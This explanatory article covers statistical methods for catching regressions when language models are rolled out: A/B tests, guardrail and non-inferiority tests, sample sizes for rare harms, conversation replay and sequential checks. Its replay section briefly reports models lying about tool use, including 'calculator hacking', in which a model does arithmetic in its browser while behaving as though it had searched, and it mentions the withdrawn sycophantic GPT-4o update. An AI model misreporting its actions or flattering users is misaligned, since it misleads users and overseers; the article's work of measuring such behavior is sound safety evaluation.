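# Guardrail metrics and A/B tests for catching regressions in language model rollouts

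## How a model update is tested on users before full release

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants regularly replace the language model behind them. A new version changes how the product answers every kind of question at once, and it often makes some answers worse. Engineers call such a decline a regression. To catch regressions early, a company can run an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small random share of its users, keeps others on the old version, and compares how often users in each group rate an answer badly, ask for another one, or come back the next day.

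A/B testing is older than chatbots. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) describes its use at Microsoft's search engine Bing, which was by then running more than 200 experiments at once. Language models are harder to judge than most web features because they rarely fail completely, the way a broken checkout button stops every purchase. *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, by the Microsoft engineer Burns (2025), points out that a new model seldom gives a clean "working" or "broken" signal. Some responses improve and others get worse, so the team has to measure across many users to learn whether the model is better overall. Even a favorable result can be misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after a favorable A/B test, and withdrew it within days.

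### From offline evaluation to full release

Suppose a developer has trained a new version of its assistant to give fuller answers. Engineers first evaluate it offline, running the old and new versions on a fixed set of prompts, without live users, and comparing the results. GitHub runs such tests on its coding assistant, Copilot, before making any change to the live product. The tests are inexpensive and don't expose users to a bad model. Microsoft advises that they work best when the right answers are known.

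GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes testing a language model meant to weed out false alarms from secret scanning, a service that looks for passwords and keys left in program code. Before testing, the team set a limit on how far recall (the share of real credentials that the system catches) could fall, and it did not advance any configuration that exceeded that limit. The system eventually cut false alarms by 95% on the offline dataset while keeping recall within the limit. GitHub treated this as grounds for starting an online experiment and did not claim that it proved how the system would behave in production. Offline evaluation can stop failures that someone has thought to write a prompt for, but it would not stop the invented update if users began to tire of its fuller answers on the third day.

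Internal testing comes next. The team behind Azure Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's cloud service, could try releases on some 100,000 employees, according to TechTarget's *SREs map uncharted territory with LLMOps* (2025), a report on a talk by Burns. The team also used language models to write tens of thousands of test cases and grade the answers. Some engineers in the audience doubted that a model could be trusted to grade other models, and Burns said that people must evaluate the system at some stage. A trial on employees can catch broken integrations, slow replies and oddities that anyone would notice within an hour. But employees are a poor sample of the public, because few of them will bring a medical worry or a homework problem to a tool that their colleagues built.

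The small A/B test is the first step that reaches the public. If it goes well, the company begins a staged rollout, gradually raising the share of users on the new version and checking the metrics before each increase. *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (2026), a guide on the personal blog tianpan.co, gives an example sequence of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%. If a check fails, the team returns users to the old version, which in a well-built system takes a single configuration change.

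The early steps can stop crashes, error messages and sharp jumps in bad ratings while they affect only one user in a hundred. Speed matters more than precision at this stage. Airbnb built a system that delivers results almost in real time, but only for the first 24 hours of an experiment. Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues explain in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production* that a day is long enough to catch major problems before slower, more complete analyses take over. The later steps include more users, which reveals smaller harms and faults that appear only under heavy load. At 100%, no one remains on the old version, so the comparison ends. Developers can still roll back the update, but by then any harm has already reached all users and can only be cut short. Developers vary this sequence, and OpenAI has its own review steps.

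### One comparison, worked through

In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to a control arm, which keeps the old version, or a treatment arm, which gets the new one. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a Microsoft paper on misread experiments, explains that seasons, competitors' moves and other product launches then affect both arms equally, so a difference between them must come from the update. TechTarget reports that an outage anywhere in Azure lowered the ratings of the Burns team's tools because people were "a little bit grumpy". A team that compared that week's ratings with the previous week's would have blamed the model, but in an A/B test the outage would lower ratings equally in both arms.

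Suppose 10,000 users in each arm use the assistant for a week, and 500 users in the control arm (5.0%) and 570 in the treatment arm (5.7%) press the thumbs-down button at least once. If each user scores 1 for having pressed the button and 0 otherwise, these rates are the means of the two arms, and the difference in means is 0.7 percentage points.

Some of that difference could be luck, since another random draw of users would have given slightly different counts. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary from draw to draw:

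SE = √(0.050 × 0.950 / 10,000 + 0.057 × 0.943 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0032, or 0.32 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, here from about 0.1 to 1.3 points. If the developer repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two versions had the same thumbs-down rate. The observed difference is 2.2 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. By convention, a result with a p-value under 0.05 is "statistically significant", so the developer would conclude that the new version draws more thumbs-down.

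When a test gives a p-value of 0.03, the chance that the update is harmless depends partly on how often updates do harm, so it can't be read as 3%. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) works out the corresponding chance for improvements, assuming a significance threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. It finds that 89% of significant results are genuine if one idea in three works, but only 3.1% are if one in five hundred does.

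### Why the analysis counts users

Responses to the same user are not independent. A user in a bad mood may press thumbs-down twenty times, while many others never press it. If ten thousand users receive half a million responses in a week, treating each response as a separate observation makes the sample look fifty times larger than counting each user once, and the calculated standard error is too small.

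If each user rates m responses and any two ratings from the same user have a correlation of ρ, the true variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance calculated by assuming that all ratings are independent. For 50 responses per user and a modest correlation of 0.1, that factor is 5.9, so the true standard error is about 2.4 times the calculated one. A difference that appears to be three standard errors from zero is then only about 1.2 away and could easily be due to chance.

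Assigning each user to one version also keeps the product consistent. If the version were chosen at random for every request, style and behavior would change in the middle of a conversation, according to tianpan.co. Some outcomes, such as whether someone returns the following week, can only be measured per user.

Even with users as the unit, a ratio can mislead when its denominator changes. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on the news site MSN.com in which moving a block of links higher up the page cut its click-through rate by 40%. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but the number of times users saw it rose by 200%. A chatbot's thumbs-down rate per response could also fall misleadingly if the new version asked more clarifying questions, adding responses that users didn't rate. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend reporting the numerator and denominator separately alongside any ratio. They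 also prefer to calculate the ratio for each user and then average over users, so that a few very heavy users cannot dominate the result.

### Success metrics and guardrail metrics

The success metric measures whether an update achieves its purpose. For an assistant, this might be the share of users who return within a week. A guardrail metric must not get worse by more than a stated amount, whatever happens to the success metric. The developer might choose the thumbs-down rate and the waiting time for an answer as guardrails.

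Most chatbot metrics come from a handful of signals:

- **Thumbs rating:** the user marks a response as good or bad.
- **Regeneration:** the user asks for a new response to the same prompt.
- **Side-by-side choice:** the product shows two responses to one prompt and records which the user prefers.
- **Return rate:** the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month.

Any of these metrics can be a success metric or a guardrail, depending on what the test is meant to improve. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, give an example from Spotify. A test meant to increase minutes of music uses minutes of podcasts as its guardrail, since listeners might merely switch from podcasts to music. A podcast team could reverse the roles.

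Guardrail metrics grew out of web experimentation, where teams could easily meet a single target in ways that did harm. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, gives Bing as an example. A team judged on revenue alone could fill the site with advertisements, so Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, such as sessions per user. Microsoft was using the term "guardrail metric" by 2017, when Dmitriev and colleagues defined guardrails as metrics that do not clearly show whether a feature succeeded but that a team does not want to harm significantly. Their example was page load time. Microsoft tolerated the slight slowdown that nearly any new feature causes, but generally did not allow large ones.

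With a success metric, a company mainly risks a false positive, which leads it to ship something useless, whereas Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* explains that the main risk with a guardrail is a false negative, which means missing real harm. On a page that promotes its experimentation software, Spotify says that it rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrails detect regressions. That figure overstates how often guardrails alone stopped a harmful change, because it includes experiments whose success metric failed to improve.

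### Checks on the experiment itself

A guardrail result is reliable only if the experiment ran as designed, so teams also monitor metrics that check the test itself rather than the users' experience. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) calls these "trust-related" guardrails, while Schultzberg and colleagues put them in a separate category, quality metrics. The separate name is useful because a rise in thumbs-down ratings is a reason to fix the model, whereas a failed quality check is a reason to disregard those ratings until somebody has found the fault.

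The standard check looks for a sample ratio mismatch, a split of users between the arms that differs from the planned split by more than chance allows. Suppose the invented developer planned an even split, and the logs hold 100,000 users in the control arm and 98,000 in the treatment arm. An even split would have put 99,000 in each. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared deviations, each divided by the expected count:

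χ² = 1,000² / 99,000 + 1,000² / 99,000 ≈ 20.2.

If assignment and logging were working correctly, a split at least this uneven would occur in about seven tests in a million. The platform in Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* runs this check first and withholds a test's results if the p-value is below 0.0005, so the developer would not see any thumbs-down figures. The same ratio in a smaller test, with 1,000 users against 980, would not suggest a fault, because χ² would be only 0.2 and the p-value about 0.65.

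Even a 2% gap can distort the result, because missing users are rarely typical. Microsoft describes an MSN team that increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16 and was surprised to see engagement drop. The sample ratio check had failed, and an investigation found that some people had engaged with the new carousel so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. Once the team corrected this, the result reversed. A chatbot test could have the opposite error. If the new version were so slow that some users closed the app before it sent its log, the data would omit the treatment arm's unhappiest users, and the new version's ratings would look better than they were. In an analysis that Microsoft cites, about 6% of its A/B tests had a sample ratio mismatch.

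### "Significantly worse?" and the non-inferiority test

Once the data are sound, the developer needs a rule for deciding whether to block the update. The simplest is to block it if the guardrail metric is significantly worse in the treatment arm and let it through otherwise. This rule would have blocked the hypothetical update in the experiment with 10,000 users per arm.

If the developer runs the same test with 1,000 users per arm and sees the same rates, 5.0% and 5.7%, the standard error grows to about 1.0 point, the confidence interval runs from −1.3 to 2.7 points, and the p-value is about 0.49. The difference is not significant, so the update passes. If those are the true rates, a test of this size has only about a 10% chance of finding the new version significantly worse, which is the test's statistical power. A harmful update would therefore pass about nine times in ten, and even more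 often with fewer users. Even with 10,000 users per arm, the power is only about 60%, well below the customary 80%.

The flaw lies in reading a lack of evidence as good news. Spotify warns its customers that, under a rule of this kind, finding no evidence of deterioration does not imply a neutral result. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer fixes a margin Δ in advance, the largest worsening it will accept, and presumes that the update is worse by at least that much until the data show otherwise. Stitch Fix's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019) writes out the hypotheses for a metric that should be high, with A as the old version and B as the new:

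H₀: μ_B − μ_A ≤ −Δ  against  H₁: μ_B − μ_A > −Δ.

The update passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above −Δ. For thumbs-down, where a higher rate is worse, the whole interval must lie below +Δ. With a 95% interval, an update that is worse by exactly Δ passes about 2.5% of the time, regardless of how many users take part.

Let the margin be 0.5 points. The two rules then part ways:

| Users per arm | Thumbs-down rate, old and new | Difference, with 95% interval (points) | Blocked only if "significantly worse" | Non-inferiority test, margin 0.5 |
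|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0%, 5.7% | 0.7 (−1.3 to 2.7) | passes | fails |
| 10,000 | 5.0%, 5.7% | 0.7 (0.1 to 1.3) | blocked | fails |
| 100,000 | 5.0%, 5.1% | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) | passes | passes |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0%, 5.1% | 0.1 (0.04 to 0.16) | blocked | passes |

The last row shows the opposite weakness of the simple rule. With a million users per arm, the rule blocks an update because a metric worsened by an amount the developer had decided in advance to tolerate.

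The non-inferiority test also has drawbacks. With 1,000 users per arm, it would fail an update even if the thumbs-down rate were 5.0% in both arms, because the confidence interval would still include an increase of up to 1.9 points. Someone must also choose the margin, which means deciding how much harm is acceptable. For a product with ten million weekly users, a half-point margin would allow up to 50,000 more people a week to give a thumbs-down. Spotify has found that inexperienced teams set margins so tight that they block good features or so loose that they miss real damage. It suggests starting with the simple rule, which Spotify says catches the obvious regressions, and adopting margins later. This is reasonable for a team learning to use guardrails, but until the team adopts margins, a "pass" from a small test is weak evidence of safety.

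Airbnb's published rules fall between the two approaches. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), a summary of an article by the company's data scientists, describes three of them. The first escalates an experiment for review if the estimated drop in a metric exceeds a threshold t. The second requires the experiment to run until the standard error is below a set fraction of t, such as 0.8t. The third escalates any statistically significant drop, however small, in especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

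The second rule stops a team from passing an update on almost no data, but harmful updates can still pass. At a standard error of 0.8t, an update that truly lowers the metric by t triggers the first rule only half the time. One that lowers it by 2t triggers it about nine times in ten, and a harmless one about one time in ten. A non-inferiority test with margin t would be far stricter, passing a harmless update only about a quarter of the time on the same data. Airbnb accepts the looser rule partly for speed, and people review the experiments it flags, stopping about five of the 25 or so flagged each month. The company can also raise t for experiments that cover a smaller share of users, so that they take a similar time to finish. In a staged rollout, this would make the tolerance for harm widest at the first step, when the fewest people have the new version.

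## Sample size and the detection of rare harms

With 10,000 users per arm, the hypothetical thumbs-down test had only a 60% chance of catching a rise from about 5% to 5.7%. The harms that worry developers most are much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates, from an initial analysis of live traffic, that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Before starting a test, a developer can calculate how many users it would need to detect a change in a rate this low.

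### The sample-size formula

Let p1 be the share of users who show a behavior under the old version, p2 the share under the new one, and n the number of users in each arm. The standard error of the difference between the arms is

SE = √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n).

The difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Chance scatters the observed difference around the true one, and it lands no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one, or anywhere above it, 80% of the time. For 80% power, the true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting p2 − p1 equal to 2.8 SE and solving for n gives

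n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 would raise the power to 90% and require about a third more users. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation among users in the two arms. The denominator is the square of the difference, so halving the difference that a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of users needed. By this formula, the thumbs-down test would have needed about 16,200 users per arm.

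For a behavior that doubles from 0.07% to 0.14% of users, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.0006995 + 0.0013980) / 0.0007² ≈ 34,000.

If the rate of a behavior rises by 20%, from 0.07% to 0.084%, the test needs about 620,000 users per arm to detect the change. For a harm that affects one user in 100,000, detecting even a doubling requires about 2.4 million users per arm.

When a behavior is rare, a test's power depends more on the number of affected users than on the size of the arms. Detecting a doubling with 80% power takes about 24 affected users in the control arm and 47 in the treatment arm, whether the control arm has 34,000 users or 2.4 million. Detecting a 20% rise takes about 430 and 520. A non-inferiority test needs a similarly large sample. To show that the 0.07% rate has not risen by 20% or more, the developer needs about 560,000 users per arm for a harmless update to pass 80%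 of the time.

A real test may need more users than these figures indicate, because OpenAI's 0.07% counts people in possible distress, and the model may answer most of them well. If one in ten of these people received a harmful answer, the harm would affect 0.007% of users, and detecting a doubling would take about 340,000 users per arm.

### What it means to see no cases

Small trials often turn up no cases of a serious harm. If each of n users has a probability p of being affected, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after zero cases among n users, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

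Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a behavior must have a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. A company that tried a release on 100,000 employees and saw no harm could not exclude a rate of 0.003%. On a service with 500 million weekly users, that rate would affect 15,000 people a week.

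The rule also assumes that someone would recognize a single case, which is optimistic for a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, when they searched about 700,000 live conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed their audit would reliably notice a new type only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. Under those assumptions, the lowest rate they could rule out was again about 0.003%, or 20 expected cases. The rule of three would have put the limit near 0.0004%.

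### Imperfect detection

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows which users were affected. In practice, a classifier, usually another language model, reads conversations and flags suspect ones. Suppose it catches 80% of affected users (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others (its false-positive rate). If the true rate is p, the share of users it flags is

q = 0.80p + 0.005(1 − p).

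When the true rate doubles from 0.07% to 0.14%, the share of users flagged rises by only a tenth, from 0.556% to 0.611%, because nine out of ten flagged users in the control arm are false alarms. With these flag rates, the formula gives about 300,000 users per arm instead of 34,000.

| True rate under old and new version | Users per arm, perfect detection | Users per arm, with this classifier |
|---|---|---|
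| 0.07%, 0.14% | 34,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.07%, 0.084% | 620,000 | 7.1 million |
| 0.001%, 0.002% | 2.4 million | 1.2 billion |

Nearly all of the increase in sample size comes from false positives. With a classifier that missed the same fifth of cases but produced no false positives, the test would need only about 42,000 users per arm to detect the doubling from 0.07%. OpenAI likens the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A developer who wants to catch most cases has to accept some false positives.

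Instead of enrolling more users, a developer can have people review the flags. At 42,000 users per arm, the classifier would flag about 490 people in total. If reviewers could remove every false alarm, the developer would avoid enrolling another 250,000 users in each arm. The reduction would be smaller in practice because reviewers disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge responses to people in distress, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

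Review also guards against mistaking a rise in false positives for a rise in harm. If the new version wrote in a warmer style that the classifier mistook for trouble slightly more often, raising its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.556%, flags would rise as much as if the harm had doubled. Adding more users would only make that false result more convincing. Reviewers could tell the two cases apart by reading flagged conversations from both arms without knowing which arm each came from.

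### When sample size is the limit

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A test arm with 1% of those users would hold 5 million people. At a rate of 0.07%, about 3,500 of them would show the behavior under the old version, and 7,000 would if the new version doubled the rate. Arms this large could reveal a rise of about 7% with perfect detection, or about 24% with the imperfect classifier. If a test like this misses a doubling, the most likely reason is that nobody was measuring the behavior.

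Even if every user of the service took part in the test, the classifier could not detect a doubling of a one-in-100,000 harm. For harms this rare, a more accurate measure would help far more than a larger test arm.

In a product with a million weekly users, a 1% arm holds 10,000 people. Seven of them would show the behavior under the old version and 14 if the rate doubled, a difference too small to rely on. Detecting the doubling would require about 3.4% of users in each arm with perfect detection and about 30% with the imperfect classifier. With that classifier, the developer would have to give the harmful version to 300,000 people to find out that it was harmful. The first step of a staged rollout, with 1% of users, would reveal almost nothing about harms of this kind.

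### How averages dilute a severe effect

A harm can be common within a small group and still be hard to detect in the overall average. Suppose that 60% of users normally return within a week, and an update lowers that rate to 40% for a group that makes up 1% of users, without affecting anyone else. The overall return rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, and a test would need about 940,000 users per arm to detect the drop.

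If the developer compared only members of that group, 94 people per arm would be enough. A test with 9,400 users per arm would include that many, so analyzing the group separately cuts the required test size by a factor of 100. Dilution can even reverse the result. If the return rate of the other 99% rose by 0.3 points, the overall rate would rise by 0.1 points, and a large enough test would show an improvement.

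To analyze a group separately, the developer has to know which group to look at and identify its members from data collected before the test. Suppose it instead defined the group as users who discussed a personal crisis during the test. If the new version encouraged more people to open up, the group in the treatment arm would contain different kinds of people from the group in the control arm, making the comparison unfair. Checking dozens of groups also produces false alarms, as any set of repeated tests does.

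### Reducing noise with earlier data

One way to get more from the same users is to subtract the variation that was there before the test began. The standard method is CUPED, short for "controlled experiment using pre-experiment data". For each user, the analyst takes the outcome Y, such as the number of days the person used the assistant during the test, and the same measure X from the weeks before it. The adjusted outcome is

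Y′ = Y − θ(X − X̄), with θ = cov(X, Y) / var(X),

where X̄ is the average of X over both arms. A heavy user's score goes down and a light user's goes up, so that what remains is closer to the change in each person's behavior. Random assignment gives both arms the same average X apart from chance, so the adjustment doesn't bias the comparison. It multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. If ρ is 0.7, the variance falls by 49%, and the test needs about half as many users.

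CUPED works well for habitual behavior but does little for rare events. Suppose that a fifth of the users who show the 0.07% behavior in one week show it again in the next. The correlation between the two weeks is then about 0.2, so CUPED reduces the required sample by only 4%. It also doesn't help with new users, because they have no history.

### Oversampling sensitive conversations

When careful review is the bottleneck, a developer can concentrate it on the conversations most likely to go wrong. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers who read 10,000 random responses will find about one harmful response. If an inexpensive screen can pick out 1% of responses that contain 80% of the harmful ones, the rate within that 1% is 0.8%, and reviewers who read 10,000 of them will find about 80. To detect a doubling of the harm rate, reviewers would need to read about 2,900 screened responses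 per arm instead of 235,000 random ones, provided each came from a different user. Screening reduces the labor but not the traffic required, since each arm must still produce 290,000 responses to screen.

To recover the rate for all traffic, the analyst multiplies the rate in the screened part by its 1% share and adds an estimate for the rest. That estimate is imprecise. If reviewers read 5,000 of the unscreened responses and find no harm, the upper bound from the rule of three is still 0.06%, six times the true rate for all traffic. Oversampling can therefore show that a known harm has become more common in the screened part, but not that harm is rare elsewhere. A real screen may also be much weaker than the one in this example. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated were only about twice as likely to contain problems.

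Developers also oversample when they build offline evaluations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports new test sets on mental health and emotional reliance, built around cases that existing models had handled badly. The share of acceptable responses on the mental health set rose from 27.3% for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model to 92.6% for the October version. A gap that wide would be visible with a few dozen prompts. But OpenAI warns that error rates on these sets don't represent average traffic. Choosing prompts because older models failed on them also creates a selection effect, since a new version that fails on different prompts will look better even if it fails just as often overall.

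### Replaying recorded conversations

A developer can test a new model without hand-picking prompts or exposing users to it by replaying ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the candidate model write the next response. A language model grader then labeled the response for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool use. The team used the share of responses with each label to forecast the live rate, and checked the forecast after release by running the same grader on real traffic.

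No user sees the new version's responses in a replay, so only computing power and recorded traffic limit the sample size. Running both versions on the same conversations also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version misbehaves in 70 of 100,000 conversations and the new one in 140, including 50 in which both misbehave. Those 50 don't affect the difference between the versions, which leaves 20 conversations in which only the old version misbehaves and 90 in which only the new one does. Detecting the doubling would then take about 17,600 conversations, each replayed through both versions, compared with 34,000 per version if the two ran on separate conversations.

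Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the live rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's established sets of difficult prompts. Its predictions of the rates themselves were less accurate. For harassment, replay predicted 27.5 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5 and 38.6 for GPT-5.1, while the live rates were 32.0 and 70.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

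For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model, GPT-5.2. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose live rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer can't know before release which categories those will be.

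The replay forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's live rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected a sharp drop, when the rate in fact tripled. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI may therefore be able to fix much of the forecast error through engineering, though it had not yet shown this for ordinary chats.

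Replay also has limits that better engineering won't remove. It can't produce a thumbs rating or a return rate, because no user reads the response. A harm that builds up over a long conversation may not appear, since the old model wrote all the earlier responses. Preliminary experiments with several simulated turns did not meaningfully improve OpenAI's estimates, but those estimates concerned misbehavior that a grader could spot in a single response. The team also left out temporary chats, which users might well prefer for sensitive topics.

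Detecting rare events still depends on sample size. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one message in 200,000. A sample of 200,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no examples of a behavior that occurs at exactly that rate.

Coding assistants are harder to replay than chatbots because their responses depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the tools. In a test on coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair initially chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5% once the imitator could consult the original session, the code from that time, and a record of past tool responses, among other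 aids. Guessing would give 50%.

A small developer may have too little recorded traffic to use these methods. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, WildChat forecasts missed the live rates by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to decide a release. Sheahan and Carroll also found much larger errors for the kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to tool use, so public chats are least useful to developers of coding assistants.

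### Extrapolating to events too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size, yet almost certain to occur across billions of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of such failures from tests in which none occur. A model's answer to the same query varies between attempts, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. Each query therefore has some probability of producing the harmful behavior, which they call its elicitation probability. Even when every sampled answer is safe, this probability is higher for some queries than for others, and the queries with the highest probabilities account for most of the risk.

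Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is often close to a straight line, aψ + b, for large ψ. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to higher scores.

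Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a probability p of at least one in a million of eliciting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Between these two levels of rarity, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in rarity, the worst query in 100,000 would elicit a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, and the worst in a million about 6.5%. Developers could then predict a likely failure at full scale from a test that had produced no harmful answers.

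The team tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler curve fitted to all the queries, not just the most dangerous ones, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they would lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

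The main drawback is the amount of computation required. In most of the experiments, the team measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass. But to estimate the chance of any useful harmful answer, they had to sample at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation with importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sample from that version and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If an answer has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in 100 under the unsafe one, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a case.

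Extrapolation works only if future queries resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, but people trying to misuse a model will change their approach once it refuses. A forecast that is typically off by several-fold also could not serve as a guardrail against a doubling in the rate of harm, let alone a 20% rise. Such a forecast is better suited to judging, before release, whether a harm that never appeared in testing is likely to appear afterward.

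## Repeated checks and multiple metrics during a staged rollout

The power calculations so far assume that a developer analyzes each test once, on one metric, after reaching a planned sample size. During a staged rollout, dashboards update dozens of metrics all day, and the team wants to act as soon as one turns bad. Checking often and watching many metrics both raise the number of false alarms. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but make real harm harder to detect.

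### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose an update has no effect on thumbs-down ratings. A single test at the 5% level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If the developer instead tests five times at equal intervals as data come in, and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises to 14.2%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this in 1969, and the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* repeats their figures, which reach 37.4% for 100 checks and 53.0% for 1,000. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives a rate of nearly 20% for ten checks. If a dashboard refreshes hourly, the developer can check for a significant result 168 times in a week, which would push the false-alarm rate above 37%.

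Even when an update is harmless, the observed difference drifts up and down by chance, and frequent checks are more likely to find it at an extreme. Each check reuses the earlier data, so the false alarm rate grows more slowly than it would across separate experiments. Five separate experiments would produce at least one false alarm 22.6% of the time. The rate still keeps growing with more checks, and *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) points out that a developer who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to reach significance.

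### Stopping for success and stopping for harm

Medical researchers may end a trial early to protect participants from an unexpected harm or to get an effective treatment to other patients sooner, according to *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes*, a paper on plasma donation trials. A developer can stop a test for either reason too, but stopping by mistake has very different consequences in the two cases.

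If the developer declares success because of a chance run of good results, the company ships a useless or harmful update, and the test ends before any slow-developing harm can appear. Skovlund (1998) warns in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* that early stopping can exaggerate a treatment's benefit, and that the treatment that looks worse in the first months sometimes turns out better in the long run. A chatbot update is rarely urgent enough to justify the risk of stopping early.

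Stopping a rollout for a harm that isn't there delays the release and wastes some engineering time. Missing a real harm is worse, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms when looking for harm than when looking for success. There is still a limit, because false alarms erode developers' trust in the tests and send them searching for faults that don't exist, as Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*.

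Schultzberg and colleagues prove that adding tests for deterioration can only lower the chance of shipping a useless update, because these tests can block an update but can't approve one. In their simulations of Spotify's method, they test for deterioration ten times during each experiment but test for success and non-inferiority only once, at the end. This schedule also suits a model rollout, where the team needs to detect harm quickly but can wait to confirm success.

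### Group-sequential boundaries and alpha spending

The oldest remedy is to plan a fixed number of looks and use a stricter threshold at each, so that the false-alarm rate over all of them is 5%. Skovlund gives the thresholds for two common designs, named after the statisticians who proposed them:

| Look | Ordinary test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
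| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0417 |

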